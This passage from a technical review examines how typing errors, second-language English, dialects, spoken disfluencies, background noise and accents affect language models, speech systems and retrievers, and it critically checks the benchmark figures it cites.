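| Qwen | 1.7, 4, 8 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

For the largest Gemma model, 3.7% is a little over two points. Qwen does not follow the pattern, so size alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

Losses also differed between languages. At the 10% rate, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 9.7% in Arabic, but only 2.8% in French and 1.5% in German. In English it gained 2.0%, presumably by chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope best in languages with the Latin alphabet and plenty of training text, and that English is consistently among the most robust. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

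Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may increase brittleness, but a model that starts with a higher score also has more points to lose. Varying the number of solved examples in the prompt from zero to five had little effect on the size of the drop.

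They repeated the test on a much harder set of 60 competition problems, using three Qwen models and five languages. Scores again fell as errors increased, with the largest drops in Bengali. Each answer is worth 1.7 points, though, so a small drop may reflect only one or two problems.

One comparison suggests that MulTypo is a mild test. Zhao and colleagues also inserted real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history at the same rates and tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on the results. They describe MulTypo's effect as generally between those of the Wikipedia misspellings and the cruder program, but in their figures MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. On maths at the 70% rate, the model scored 38.8% with MulTypo, 16.4% with the Wikipedia misspellings and 12.0% with the cruder program. One likely reason is that MulTypo protects number words, if the other two methods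 did not. The Wikipedia list also includes some edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

### Typing errors in Japanese

Japanese users usually type a word's sound in Latin letters, and software called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters. One slip can therefore change the whole word. Typing "sanka" produces the word for "participation", but "sanak" produces a meaningless mixture of characters. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this process in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven open models. They changed about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer options clean.

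The average score was 60.9% on clean questions. It fell by 4.7 points when the program swapped two keystrokes and by 6.7 points when it replaced one. On the commonsense questions, the easiest of the three sets, the average fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swaps and 73.0% with replacements. These losses are large for a 10% error rate, and the conversion step probably explains much of them, because the garbled word may share no characters with the original.

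Choosing the wrong word among several that sound the same lowered scores by only 0.4 points. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually gave enough context. The effect may also have been small because the program could make this error only in words from a prepared list. On the commonsense questions, most models scored exactly the same with and without the error, so many of those questions may not have changed.

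This study appeared in October 2026, but its largest models have 20 billion parameters. Like the work of Zhao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, it includes no model released since mid-2026. Larger models mostly lost less, so the newest ones may well lose less still, but these studies did not measure that.

### Second-language English and typing errors together

Many people who use these models in English learned it as a second language, and they also make typing errors. Liu and colleagues, at Harvard, tested these two sources of noise separately and together. They used MulTypo to produce the typing errors and a program from *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) to produce the second-language English. The program rewrites standard American English as a dialect or as the English of learners with a given first language and proficiency level.

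Trans-EnV bases the learner versions on essays by learners and on a catalogue of the grammar that people know at each level. A language model first replaces advanced words with simpler ones. It then applies typical errors one at a time, such as a missing article or a singular noun in place of a plural. After each change, a second model checks whether the sentence still means the same thing, and the program discards the change if it does not.

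Liu and colleagues chose the beginner level and eight first languages. They measured whether the two kinds of noise simply add up with an interaction term:

interaction = (second-language drop + typing drop) − combined drop

For LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU at the 70% typing rate, second-language English lowered the score by 20.6 points, typing errors by 19.1, and both together by 26.9. The combined drop is 12.8 points smaller than the sum of the separate drops (20.6 + 19.1 − 26.9 = 12.8), which is a positive interaction. Typing errors therefore lowered the score by 12.8 points more on standard English than on second-language English.

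The table gives MMLU scores in per cent. The second-language columns are averages over the eight first languages, and the last column can be calculated from the others, apart from rounding differences.

| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 70% typos | Second-language | Second-language, 70% typos | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 0.5 |
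| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 | 12.8 |

ChatGPT-5.2 scored between 68.8% and 73.7% on the second-language versions, depending on the first language. Even the worst typing errors lowered its score less than any of these versions did.

LLaMA's large interaction depends on a clean score that may be wrong. That score, 69.2, is identical to Qwen's, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. LLaMA also appears to lose 10.5 points to the lightest typing errors on standard English, while the other three models lose two points or less. On second-language English, LLaMA loses only about one point to the same errors. If the true clean score were lower, the interaction would shrink by the same amount, so a clean score of 60 would give an interaction of 3.6.

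Liu and colleagues also report a strong interaction for ChatGPT-5.2, averaging 0.108 over the three typing-error rates. Their own scores do not support this, since the interaction calculated from them is 0.005 at the 70% rate and close to zero at the other two. On MMLU, then, the effects of the two kinds of noise roughly add up for three of the four models, and the result for the fourth is in doubt. The effects also add up on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the interaction averaged 0.001 but varied considerably between models and conditions.

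The relative effects of the two kinds of noise were different on IFEval, which uses rules to check whether a reply follows instructions. Second-language English lowered DeepSeek's score only from 0.747 to 0.741, while typing errors at the 70% rate lowered it to 0.555. ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 0.784 to 0.643 with second-language English and to 0.529 with typing errors. DeepSeek lost less than one point to beginner's English on IFEval but 16 points on MMLU, which suggests that the MMLU loss wasn't simply a failure to understand beginner's English.

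### Does the rewritten question still have the same answer?

A drop in score measures brittleness only if the rewritten question still has the same correct answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues had people review 200 rewrites that the checking model had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. The model's precision was 83.6%, so about one in six of the accepted rewrites had changed the meaning. A change of meaning doesn't always change the answer, but it can easily do so in a maths problem. In one of their examples, Joe has twice as many cars as Robert, and the rewrite says that he has "twice many car Robert". A patient reader can restore the missing words here, but the same deletions later in the problem make it harder to tell which number to double.

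Judging by the scores, many GSM8K questions seem to have lost information in their beginner-level versions. The seven models that Lee, Kim and colleagues tested scored between 91.1% and 96.4% on the original questions. On the beginner-level versions, six of the seven scored between 74.9% and 76.7%. Models of different ability would score this close together if about a fifth of the questions no longer had a recoverable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.4 points, and about 16 of those would be explained if one in six questions had become unanswerable.

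WinoGrande gives even clearer evidence that difficult wording doesn't explain the whole drop in scores. Each item has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1% on the originals and 44.6% on the beginner-level versions, and all seven models averaged below 50%. Difficult wording alone can lower a model's score to about 50%, but not below that, so either the rewriting often changed which option was right or the models often failed to pick one. The largest drop that Lee, Kim and colleagues report, 46.3%, matches Qwen-2.5-72B's result on this test, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how much accuracy learners lose.

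Lee, Kim and colleagues also left out questions that could not be rewritten in simple enough words, so only 51.6% of MMLU remained at the beginner level, compared with 92.4% of GSM8K. For a fair comparison, the clean score has to be computed on the same MMLU questions. Liu and colleagues call their conditions matched but do not report how many questions each contains.

The differences between first languages may also come from the rewriting, because each language has its own list of errors and some errors remove more information than others. Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the differences partly to training data, since French and Italian are better represented than Arabic and Turkish. But in the Harvard study, ChatGPT-5.2 scored about the same on the version for Spanish speakers (68.9%) as on the one for Arabic speakers (68.8%), even though Spanish is also well represented.

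Beginner's English probably hurts models' performance, but these results cannot show how much. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to answer the rewritten questions, so it is unclear how many still had an answer.

### Dialects and the wording of instructions

Rewriting questions in a regional dialect did much less harm. Lee, Kim and colleagues rewrote questions in 18 dialects, including Scottish, Australian and African American English. Averaged over these dialects, the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 89.3% to 87.3% on MMLU and from 96.4% to 94.2% on GSM8K. Its lowest GSM8K score was 88.0%, for Newfoundland English. WinoGrande was again the exception, and o4-mini's score there fell by more than ten points.

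The smaller drop for dialects does not prove that models understand dialect speakers better than learners, because the dialect versions contain fewer changes. On ARC, a set of science questions, the program changed 69.7% of the items for dialects and 94.5% for learners. The dialect versions also mostly alter grammar and leave the facts unchanged. In one maths problem, "There are 66 fish" becomes "There's 66 fishs", which does not affect the arithmetic.

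Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, got a different result for second-language phrasing by putting errors only in the instruction to translate and leaving the text to be translated unchanged. They used a language model to draft the second-language phrasings, then edited them by hand. One reads "You translate this text to" followed by the name of the language.

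Across six models and three language pairs, second-language phrasing in the instruction hardly affected translation quality, but spelling errors did. These errors mainly made models ignore parts of the instruction, for example by adding unwanted text around the translation. Switching between four correctly spelled instructions made more difference than most of the realistic errors did. An instruction to translate is short and easy to guess, so this result may not extend to exam questions, where a single missing word can change the answer.

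## What happens when the question is spoken?

Voice systems come in two designs. A cascade transcribes the question and then passes the text to a language model, while a speech language model takes the audio directly as input. NoiseQA's speech tests used a cascade of Google's recogniser and BERT.

*Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of the second design. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a trained bridge converts these into the kind of input that the language model normally gets from text tokens. The encoder often comes from a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, which also transcribes the speech in several of the cascades below, so both designs can confuse the same sounds. In a cascade, however, the language model receives only a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's tone, stress and pauses.

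### How each design gets a question wrong

Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, give examples of both designs failing on questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts text and speech, for the state fruit of Telangana. It answered "mango" to the written question but "Bathukamma", a festival, to the recording. The Telugu word for "festival" starts with the word for "fruit", so the model probably confused the two. In the cascade, a recogniser turned "What causes ringworm?" into "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". A developer can find this second error by reading the transcript, but with a speech language model the developer sees only the wrong answer.

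Both speech language models and cascades can get names wrong. In *WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a speech language model mistook the album title "My Arms, Your Hearse" for "My Arms Are Your Grave". *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested cascades on banking questions. One recogniser transcribed "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" as "Hi Monte Santesco last year", which left the language model without the shop's name.

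Only a cascade can lose punctuation, because a speech language model has no transcript. In NoiseQA, BERT scored several points lower when punctuation was missing. A speech language model must still interpret pauses. WildSpeech-Bench includes two recordings of the same words, with different pauses to show whether a musician performs on stage for the fans or performs for fans who are on the stage. A cascade can only tell the recordings apart if its recogniser marks the pause. The speech language models struggled with the pair too, although their input included the pause.

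Accents and background sound change the audio before either design processes it. Even a perfect transcript contains hesitations and self-corrections, so the language model has to work out which words to ignore.

### Self-corrections

*DISFL-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested that last problem separately. Language experts added a false start or a correction to 11,825 questions from the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, taking the misleading words from the passage or from its other questions. A second group judged that 96.0% of the results had the same answer as the original and that 88.5% sounded natural, and the researchers had the faulty ones rewritten. Nobody spoke the questions aloud, and the experts had to leave out "um" and "uh", which a program can easily detect.

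One passage explains that the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France, and descended from Norse raiders from Denmark, Iceland and Norway. The question "In what country is Normandy located?" became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy not Norse?" T5, a Google language model, answered "France" to the first version and "Denmark" to the second.

A system that matches keywords searches the passage for a country near the words of the question. The only name in the clean version is "Normandy", and the country nearest to it in the passage is France. The altered version contains "Norse" twice and "Normandy" once, and the first country after "Norse" in the passage is Denmark. A listener understands that "no wait" and "not" cancel "Norse", but a keyword matcher still counts "Norse" because it treats them only as two more phrases to match, and neither occurs near any answer.

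The table gives F1 for models trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions.

| Training and test questions | Model | Clean | With corrections | Accuracy drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable only | BERT | 89.63 | 78.88 | 10.75 |
| Answerable only | T5 | 93.71 | 80.39 | 13.32 |
| Answerable and unanswerable | BERT | 77.46 | 57.81 | 19.65 |
| Answerable and unanswerable | T5 | 89.59 | 61.64 | 27.95 |

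The 28-point drop comes mostly from T5 wrongly predicting that answerable questions had no answer. These errors rose from 71 to 1,091, while wrong answers like "Denmark" rose only from 150 to 168. Gupta and colleagues think the corrections made answerable questions look like SQuAD's unanswerable ones, which crowd workers had written to resemble real questions about the passage. When T5 always had to answer, the drop was less than half as large.

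Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. After further training on 7,182 of the altered questions, T5 scored 86.46, 24.8 points higher than before and about three points below its score on the unaltered questions. Training on only a quarter of those questions gave 83.71, and training on questions with corrections inserted by a program gave 82.27. But the same experts wrote the training and test questions under the same instructions, so T5 may have learned their particular style of correction rather than how to interpret hesitant speech.

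Disfl-QA also concentrates on the hardest kinds of disfluency, corrections and restarts, which appear in more than 90% of its questions. In Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, only 5.9% of the words are part of a disfluency, and more than half of those are simple repetitions.

By 2025, a stronger language model could handle many corrections without special training. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) took 2,300 factual questions, used a program to add nine kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity, and had synthetic voices speak the results. They tested 22 speech language models and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. In one kind of disturbance, the speaker asks other questions before the real one. For example, the speaker asks for the capital of Italy, says "No, wait" and then asks for the capital of France.

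Each score is a share of the system's accuracy on undisturbed speech. With corrections at the medium level, the cascade kept 99% of its accuracy and GPT-4o-audio, OpenAI's speech version of the same model, kept 95%. The 22 speech models averaged 74%, and one of the smallest, Mini-Omni2, kept only 18%. These corrections are easier to handle than Disfl-QA's because the speaker replaces the whole question and there is no passage full of plausible wrong answers.

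In a restart, the speaker talks about something irrelevant, says "Let's start over" and then asks the question. Most speech models kept either more than 85% of their accuracy on these recordings or less than 30%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weak models fail to discard the false start. The length of the recordings could also explain the result. The irrelevant talk in the medium version lasts about 45 seconds, and some models may cut off the end of the audio, where the question is. VocalNet-qwen25-7B, for example, kept 97% of its accuracy when the question came before the irrelevant talk but 22% when it came after.

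The cascade also lost accuracy on long recordings. In the most severe version of that second arrangement, about 95 seconds of talk follow the question, and the cascade kept only 52% of its accuracy, while the speech models kept 77% on average. The headline comparison leaves this failure out because it uses the cascade's score from the medium level, where the cascade lost nothing.

### Stutters, stress and tone

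Repetition hurt the models more consistently than any other disturbance, but the harm depended on what was repeated. The table shows the percentage of clean accuracy that each system kept at the medium level.

| System | Whole word repeated | First sound repeated | Any sound repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper and GPT-4o (cascade) | 99 | 79 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 101 | 89 | 84 |
| Average of 22 speech language models | 95 | 72 | 65 |

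Repeating a whole word, as in "France, France", leaves the word intact, but repeating a sound in the middle of "capital" breaks the word up, and a speech recogniser may then transcribe it as something else. GPT-4o-audio's lead over the cascade suggests that the transcript loses some of the evidence listeners use to reconstruct the word.

Liu and colleagues also compared two recognisers, Whisper and Meta's older Wav2Vec, and which one worked better depended on the kind of noise. Under severe repetition of any sound, the cascade kept 68% of its accuracy with Wav2Vec and 58% with Whisper. Under severe white noise, it kept 9% with Wav2Vec and 70% with Whisper.

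WildSpeech-Bench, from researchers at Tencent, includes 100 human recordings of effects that synthetic voices handle badly. Two native English speakers read prepared questions with instructions on where to pause, stutter, stress a word or change tone. The other recordings contain words that are easily confused with others. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 10.

On the stuttered questions, a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the question and the language model Qwen2.5-7B answers it scored 7.03, close to GPT-4o-Audio's 7.32 and ahead of three open speech models. On questions that depend on stress, the cascade scored 2.95, the lowest of the five systems, while GPT-4o-Audio scored 5.15. A better language model couldn't fix this, because the transcript doesn't record which word the speaker stressed. Tone should cause the same problem, but on questions that depend on tone the cascade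 scored 4.12, almost the same as the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 4.13. Small differences between these scores mean little because the test has only 100 recordings for five effects.

### Background sound

*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixed speech recordings with one to four everyday sounds from a pasture, a storm, a classroom or the outdoors. Each sound was as loud as the speech, which is a harsh test. One sound gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, and four unrelated sounds have about four times the energy of the speech, which lowers the ratio to about −6 decibels. All eleven models tested were speech language models, including Qwen3-Omni-Flash and GPT-4o-mini-audio.

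Background noise lowered scores most on spoken maths problems. On 100 problems, the models averaged 67% correct with clean audio, 37% with one outdoor sound added and 3% with four. Even GPT-4o-mini-audio, which did best on clean audio at 93%, fell to 49% with one sound. When the models answered questions about a spoken passage, their average score fell only from 82 to 68 with four sounds.

RSA-Bench takes this as evidence that noise disrupts reasoning more than perception, but the tasks differ in other ways. A model that misses a sentence in a passage may still find the answer, while losing one number can make a maths problem unsolvable. Maths answers also had to match the exact number, whereas a language model marked the passage answers on a scale. RSA-Bench did not measure how well people understood the recordings, and at −6 decibels some numbers may have been inaudible to anyone.

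The type of sound mattered as well as the number. With three sounds, Qwen3-Omni-Flash solved 72% of the maths problems in the classroom but 18% outdoors. The classroom's clock ticks, coughs and typing leave gaps in which the speech is clear, while the outdoor sounds include a running stream and children playing. The type of sound also mattered in WildSpeech-Bench, where other people's speech in the background lowered scores more than animal noises, weather or traffic.

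A system that copes well with one kind of sound may not cope with another. In VocalBench-DF, GPT-4o-audio kept 96% of its accuracy with music and 97% with other people talking, but only 20% with white noise. Every other system kept at least 81% with the same white noise, so the drop may be due to something peculiar to how GPT-4o-audio processed those files.

### Dialects and British accents

According to Akkiraju and colleagues, *SD-QA* (2021) included a much wider range of speech than NoiseQA's four speakers, with spoken questions from TyDi QA in five languages and 24 dialects. They also describe *SpokenNativQA* (2025), which collected everyday questions from human speakers in Arabic and English because most spoken test sets were synthetic and centred on English.

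Haq and colleagues at the bank NatWest built CavaBench to cover British accents. Ninety people in a quiet setting read spending questions aloud from a screen, and 2,919 recordings passed inspection. The researchers then added noise, echo, competing voices and telephone effects by computer. They tested eleven versions of speech recognisers, each followed by the same language model, Gemma-4-26B. They scored the structured request that the model sends to the bank's software rather than its answers, and counted a request correct only if all five fields, such as the time period, were right.

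The hardest accent varied by recogniser, and several recognisers had their lowest error rate on Scottish speakers. Qwen3-ASR, the most accurate, had word error rates between 10.2% and 11.8% for the four accent groups, averaged over all sound conditions. Its rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4% when it processed whole recordings and 22.2% when it processed them one second at a time, as a live assistant might. The other groups' rates rose by less than three percentage points. A bank that tested Qwen3-ASR only on whole recordings would miss the much larger increase for its Scottish customers.

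For every recogniser, under most conditions, requests failed most often for a mixed group of Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands speakers. Haq and colleagues attribute this to the group's diversity, but with only about 20 speakers, the group was too small to show which of those accents caused the failures.

### Does a better transcript give a better answer?

Word error rate is usually a good guide for choosing a recogniser in a cascade. Across the eleven versions in CavaBench, average word error rate and the share of correct requests had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For Scottish speakers the correlation was only −0.29, largely because of Qwen3-ASR's one-second setup. This setup had a high word error rate, but many of its mistakes were extra filler words, and it often kept the words that the bank's software needed. With loud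 competing voices, its word error rate reached 49.8%, yet 67% of the requests were correct.

A single wrong word can do more harm than many extra ones. The recognisers sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer asking about the last 60 days would get a total for a much shorter period, with no sign of an error. They transcribed the name of one common British shop correctly in only 56.3% of 2,703 recordings. Even with clean audio, 21.9% of the requests were wrong, though the average word error rate was 6.0%. Some of those failures may have come from the language model rather than the transcription, but Haq and colleagues do not report how often the model succeeded with the exact text. They also cite Jung and Choi's 2026 study of spoken questions in Korean, which found that word error rate does not fully explain how much meaning a cascade loses.

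In Telugu, counting wrong characters may work better than counting wrong words. VākQA compares two speech recognisers by passing their transcripts to the same Gemini model, which both answered the questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Input to Gemini | Word error rate | Character error rate | Average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Telugu text | – | – | 3.63 |
| Transcript from Seamless | 30.25% | 10.12% | 3.40 |
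| Transcript from IndicWhisper | 35.23% | 22.38% | 3.09 |

Gemini lost more than twice as many points with the second recogniser as with the first (0.54 compared with 0.23). The second recogniser's character error rate is also about twice as high, but its word error rate is only a sixth higher. A wrong letter in a word ending counts as a whole wrong word but often leaves the meaning clear. Character error rate may therefore predict the loss better than word error rate, but two recognisers are too few to establish this.

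Transcription accuracy is a much weaker guide to how well speech language models answer questions. In RSA-Bench, GPT-4o-mini-audio had a word error rate of 50% on clean audiobook recordings but solved 93% of the clean maths problems. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal had the lowest word error rate, 1.67%, but solved 3% of the problems. The two tasks use different recordings, but that can't explain differences this large. A speech model can answer without producing a transcript, and when asked for one it may reply conversationally instead, which counts as many transcription errors.

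Akkiraju and colleagues also tested speech recognition and translation together, by translating the Telugu questions into English before giving them to Gemini. Transcription alone, with Seamless, lowered the average mark by 0.23 points, and translation alone lowered it by 0.58. Both together lowered it by 0.83, so the losses roughly added up, at least with these two programs. With the weakest combination of recogniser and translator, the average mark was 2.44.

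### What synthetic and read speech leave out

*VoiceBench* (2024), one of the most widely used tests of voice assistants, shows why the origin of the recordings matters. According to *WildSpeech-Bench*, it consists largely of written benchmarks, such as MMLU, read aloud by synthetic voices, mostly the same one. Some of its requests make little sense in speech, such as one for a film review without capital letters. The paper measures the effect of noise, but all the released recordings are clean.

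WildSpeech-Bench was a response to these faults. Its 1,000 main questions come from real conversations with ChatGPT and have fewer than 50 words each. Synthetic voices cloned from male and female speakers in four age groups read them out. The wording is therefore natural, but the users typed the questions rather than spoke them.

| Test set | Voices | Kind of speech | Systems tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
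| VoiceBench | Mostly synthetic | Written test questions read out | Speech language models and a cascade |
| WildSpeech-Bench | Synthetic, plus 100 human recordings | Typed questions read out; scripted recordings | Four speech language models, one cascade |
| VocalBench-DF | Synthetic | Disturbances inserted by a program | 22 speech language models; cascades with two recognisers |
| RSA-Bench | Recordings from six existing datasets | Varies by task, with added sounds | 11 speech language models |
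| VākQA | Human | Questions from quiz videos | Gemini 2.5 Flash with audio; eight language models with text |
| CavaBench | Human | Questions read from a screen | Cascades with 11 versions of recognisers |

VocalBench-DF has the widest range of hesitations, but a program placed its repetitions, fillers and pauses at random. People tend to hesitate when searching for a word, which may be the name the question depends on. Liu and colleagues present the test as relevant to people who have Parkinson's disease or have had a stroke, but none of the recordings come from such speakers. They acknowledge that synthetic speech may lack the variability of spontaneous speech, and that the test leaves out articulation disorders.

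The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The reported human score of 97% comes from raters who judged whether they could make out the intended meaning, while the speech models, which averaged 82%, had to answer the question. The human score does show that most of the recordings were intelligible.

Human recordings don't solve the problem if the speakers are reading. CavaBench's participants read finished sentences, and quiz presenters usually know what they are about to ask. *TELEVAL*'s similar scores for human and synthetic voices suggest that a real voice alone changes little for newer models. The larger gap may be between reading a question aloud and forming it while speaking, which none of the sets in the table measures.

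### Cascades compared with speech language models

A fair comparison needs the same language model in both designs, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in the models' knowledge. In WildSpeech-Bench, GPT-4o-Audio averaged 6.29 out of 10 and the cascade 5.24, but the cascade used a much smaller language model. Qwen2.5-Omni, which is built on models from the same family as the cascade's, scored 6.01. Its lead over the cascade is therefore more informative, though its extra training may have improved more than its handling of speech. Two other speech models, MiniCPM and GLM-4-Voice, scored slightly below the cascade.

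VocalBench-DF allows a more closely matched comparison. On undisturbed questions, GPT-4o answered 64.4% correctly from the original text and 60.7% from Whisper's transcripts, while GPT-4o-audio answered 61.7% correctly from the recordings. Averaged over the nine disturbances, the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95% of its undisturbed accuracy and GPT-4o-audio kept 89%. White noise accounts for the whole gap, since without it GPT-4o-audio kept 97.4% and the cascade 95.5%.

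Liu and colleagues conclude that speech language models lag behind cascades. They do on average, but most of the speech models tested are small open ones, while the cascade contains GPT-4o. The relative scores also make some weak systems look strong. Kimi-Audio kept 98% of its accuracy, more than any other system, but answered only 45.5% of the undisturbed questions correctly.

In Telugu, whether Gemini did better with audio or transcripts depended on the recogniser. Its average mark was 3.28 with audio, 3.40 with transcripts from Seamless and 3.09 with transcripts from IndicWhisper. The way VākQA was built may have favoured the cascades. The researchers used Seamless to find the questions in the videos and kept only those that closely matched IndicWhisper's output, so questions that these recognisers garbled badly may have been left out of the test.

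Adding speech can also weaken the language model. After Hsu and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-7B to audio, it lost accuracy on MMLU and on following instructions in plain text, although it did as well as before or better on GSM8K. A cascade avoids this loss because it leaves the language model unchanged.

When both designs use the same language model, neither is consistently better at answering factual questions. At least one speech language model, GPT-4o-Audio, has a clearer advantage when the meaning depends on how the speaker says the words. All the models in these direct comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so these comparisons don't show which design is better now.

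## Where in a system does noise do its damage, and can it be repaired?

In a retrieval-augmented system, a typing error can do damage both when the search program, called the retriever, looks for documents and when the language model reads the question alongside them. If the retriever returns the wrong documents, even a model that understands the misspelled question may lack the information to answer it.

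### Searching by keywords and searching by vectors

BM25, the keyword formula that did well on SQuAD, gives each document a sum of weights:

score(q, d) = Σ w(t, d), over all words t in the question q

The weight w(t, d) is zero if document d doesn't contain the word t, and it is larger for rare words than for common ones. A misspelled word usually matches nothing, so it drops out of the sum, but the other words count as before. In "when does the cannes film festival takr place", the search loses only "take". A typo in "cannes" would do much more harm, because that word distinguishes this festival from other festivals.

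A vector retriever, also called a dense retriever, uses a trained neural network to turn the question into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and does the same for every passage. It scores a passage by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A passage can score well without sharing a word with the question if the network has learned to match their meanings. But the whole question becomes a single vector, so a typo that produces odd tokens can shift the result for the entire question.

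Extra words can do more damage in BM25 than in a vector search. BM25 raises the score of every document that contains an added word, including irrelevant ones, while more words on the same subject may hardly move the question's vector.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested both kinds of search on three question sets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, HotpotQA has questions that take several Wikipedia articles to answer, and BioASQ has biomedical questions and a collection of nearly 15 million articles. For each kind of noise, they made five altered versions of every question. A program put neighbouring-key errors into 10% or 25% of the words, and GPT-4o wrote the versions with redundant text. The table gives recall at five, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the first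 five results.

| Question set | Retriever | Clean | Redundant text | 10% typos | 25% typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | BGE (vectors) | 71.8 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever (vectors) | 60.8 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 39.1 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 (keywords) | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | BGE (vectors) | 64.6 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions | Contriever (vectors) | 58.6 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 31.0 |
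| Natural Questions | BM25 (keywords) | 35.9 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ | BGE (vectors) | 36.1 | 33.0 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ | Contriever (vectors) | 34.9 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| BioASQ | BM25 (keywords) | 45.2 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Contriever and BM25 score the same on clean HotpotQA questions. With redundant text, Contriever lost less than 2 points and BM25 lost 16. With typos in a quarter of the words, Contriever lost 22 points and BM25 lost 19.

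Perçin and colleagues conclude that vector search handles redundant text better and keyword search handles typos better. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on the questions and on how one measures the loss. On Natural Questions, BM25 lost 19 points to the heavier typos and BGE lost 30, but BM25 lost a larger share of its clean score (52% compared with 47%). On BioASQ, BM25 lost more by either measure. Biomedical questions may often depend on one rare term, and BM25 loses the whole weight of that term when it contains a typo.

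On Natural Questions, BGE found almost as many relevant documents with a typo in every fourth word as BM25 found with no typos, so BM25's smaller loss doesn't make it the better choice.

Perçin and colleagues also had GPT-4o make the questions more formal in tone, which usually did the least harm, and more ambiguous, which lowered BGE's recall on Natural Questions from 64.6% to 51.6%. That drop is a poor measure of brittleness because they prompted GPT-4o to make the question "unclear to answer", and one of the suggested changes, from "rapper" to "artist", broadens what the user is asking for.

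### Spoken questions in passage retrieval

Speech recognition errors can do serious damage to search. In *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) had Google's synthetic voice read out the test questions from Natural Questions, then transcribed the recordings with the speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0. They measured the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the first five passages retrieved. With the transcribed questions, this share fell from 40.9% to 23.3% for BM25 and from 66.3% to 41.9% for a vector retriever built on BERT.

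Neither kind of search had a clear advantage, probably because a recogniser replaces words with other words instead of just misspelling them. For example, "Who is the owner of reading football club" became a question about "retting football club". The keyword search no longer has the name of the town, and may return documents about retting, a way of preparing flax. The vector search gets a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning.

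Human voices made the problem much worse. Four people, from France, Greece, India and Russia, recorded 700 of the questions between them. The vector retriever found the answer for 16.6% of the questions with these recordings, compared with 38.9% when the synthetic voice read the same 700. The word error rate was 39.6% for the human recordings, about twice the rate for the synthetic American voice on the full test set. Newer recognisers make fewer errors, so these figures are now mainly useful for comparing human and synthetic speech.

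### Finding the stage at fault

A developer can't tell from a drop in the final score whether to fix the retriever or the language model. Perçin and colleagues therefore scored the two separately. They measured the retriever by recall and tested the language model in two ways: without any documents, so that it had to rely on its own knowledge, and with only the correct documents, as if the retriever had been perfect. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

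Typos lowered the models' scores considerably when the models had no documents. With the correct documents, the scores mostly recovered, especially at the 10% rate. A model that has the article on the Cannes festival can probably work out what a misspelled question about the festival means. Testing the language model alone would therefore exaggerate how much typos harm it in a retrieval system, and would miss the harm to the search.

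Redundant text in biomedical questions lowered BGE's recall by only 3 points but made the final answers much worse. The models also did much worse on these questions when they had the correct documents, so a better retriever would not have solved the problem.

Perçin and colleagues checked this by correlating the change in each stage's score with the change in the final score, question by question. The table gives their correlations for BGE with Llama 3.1, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

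| Question set and noise | Search | Answering from correct documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
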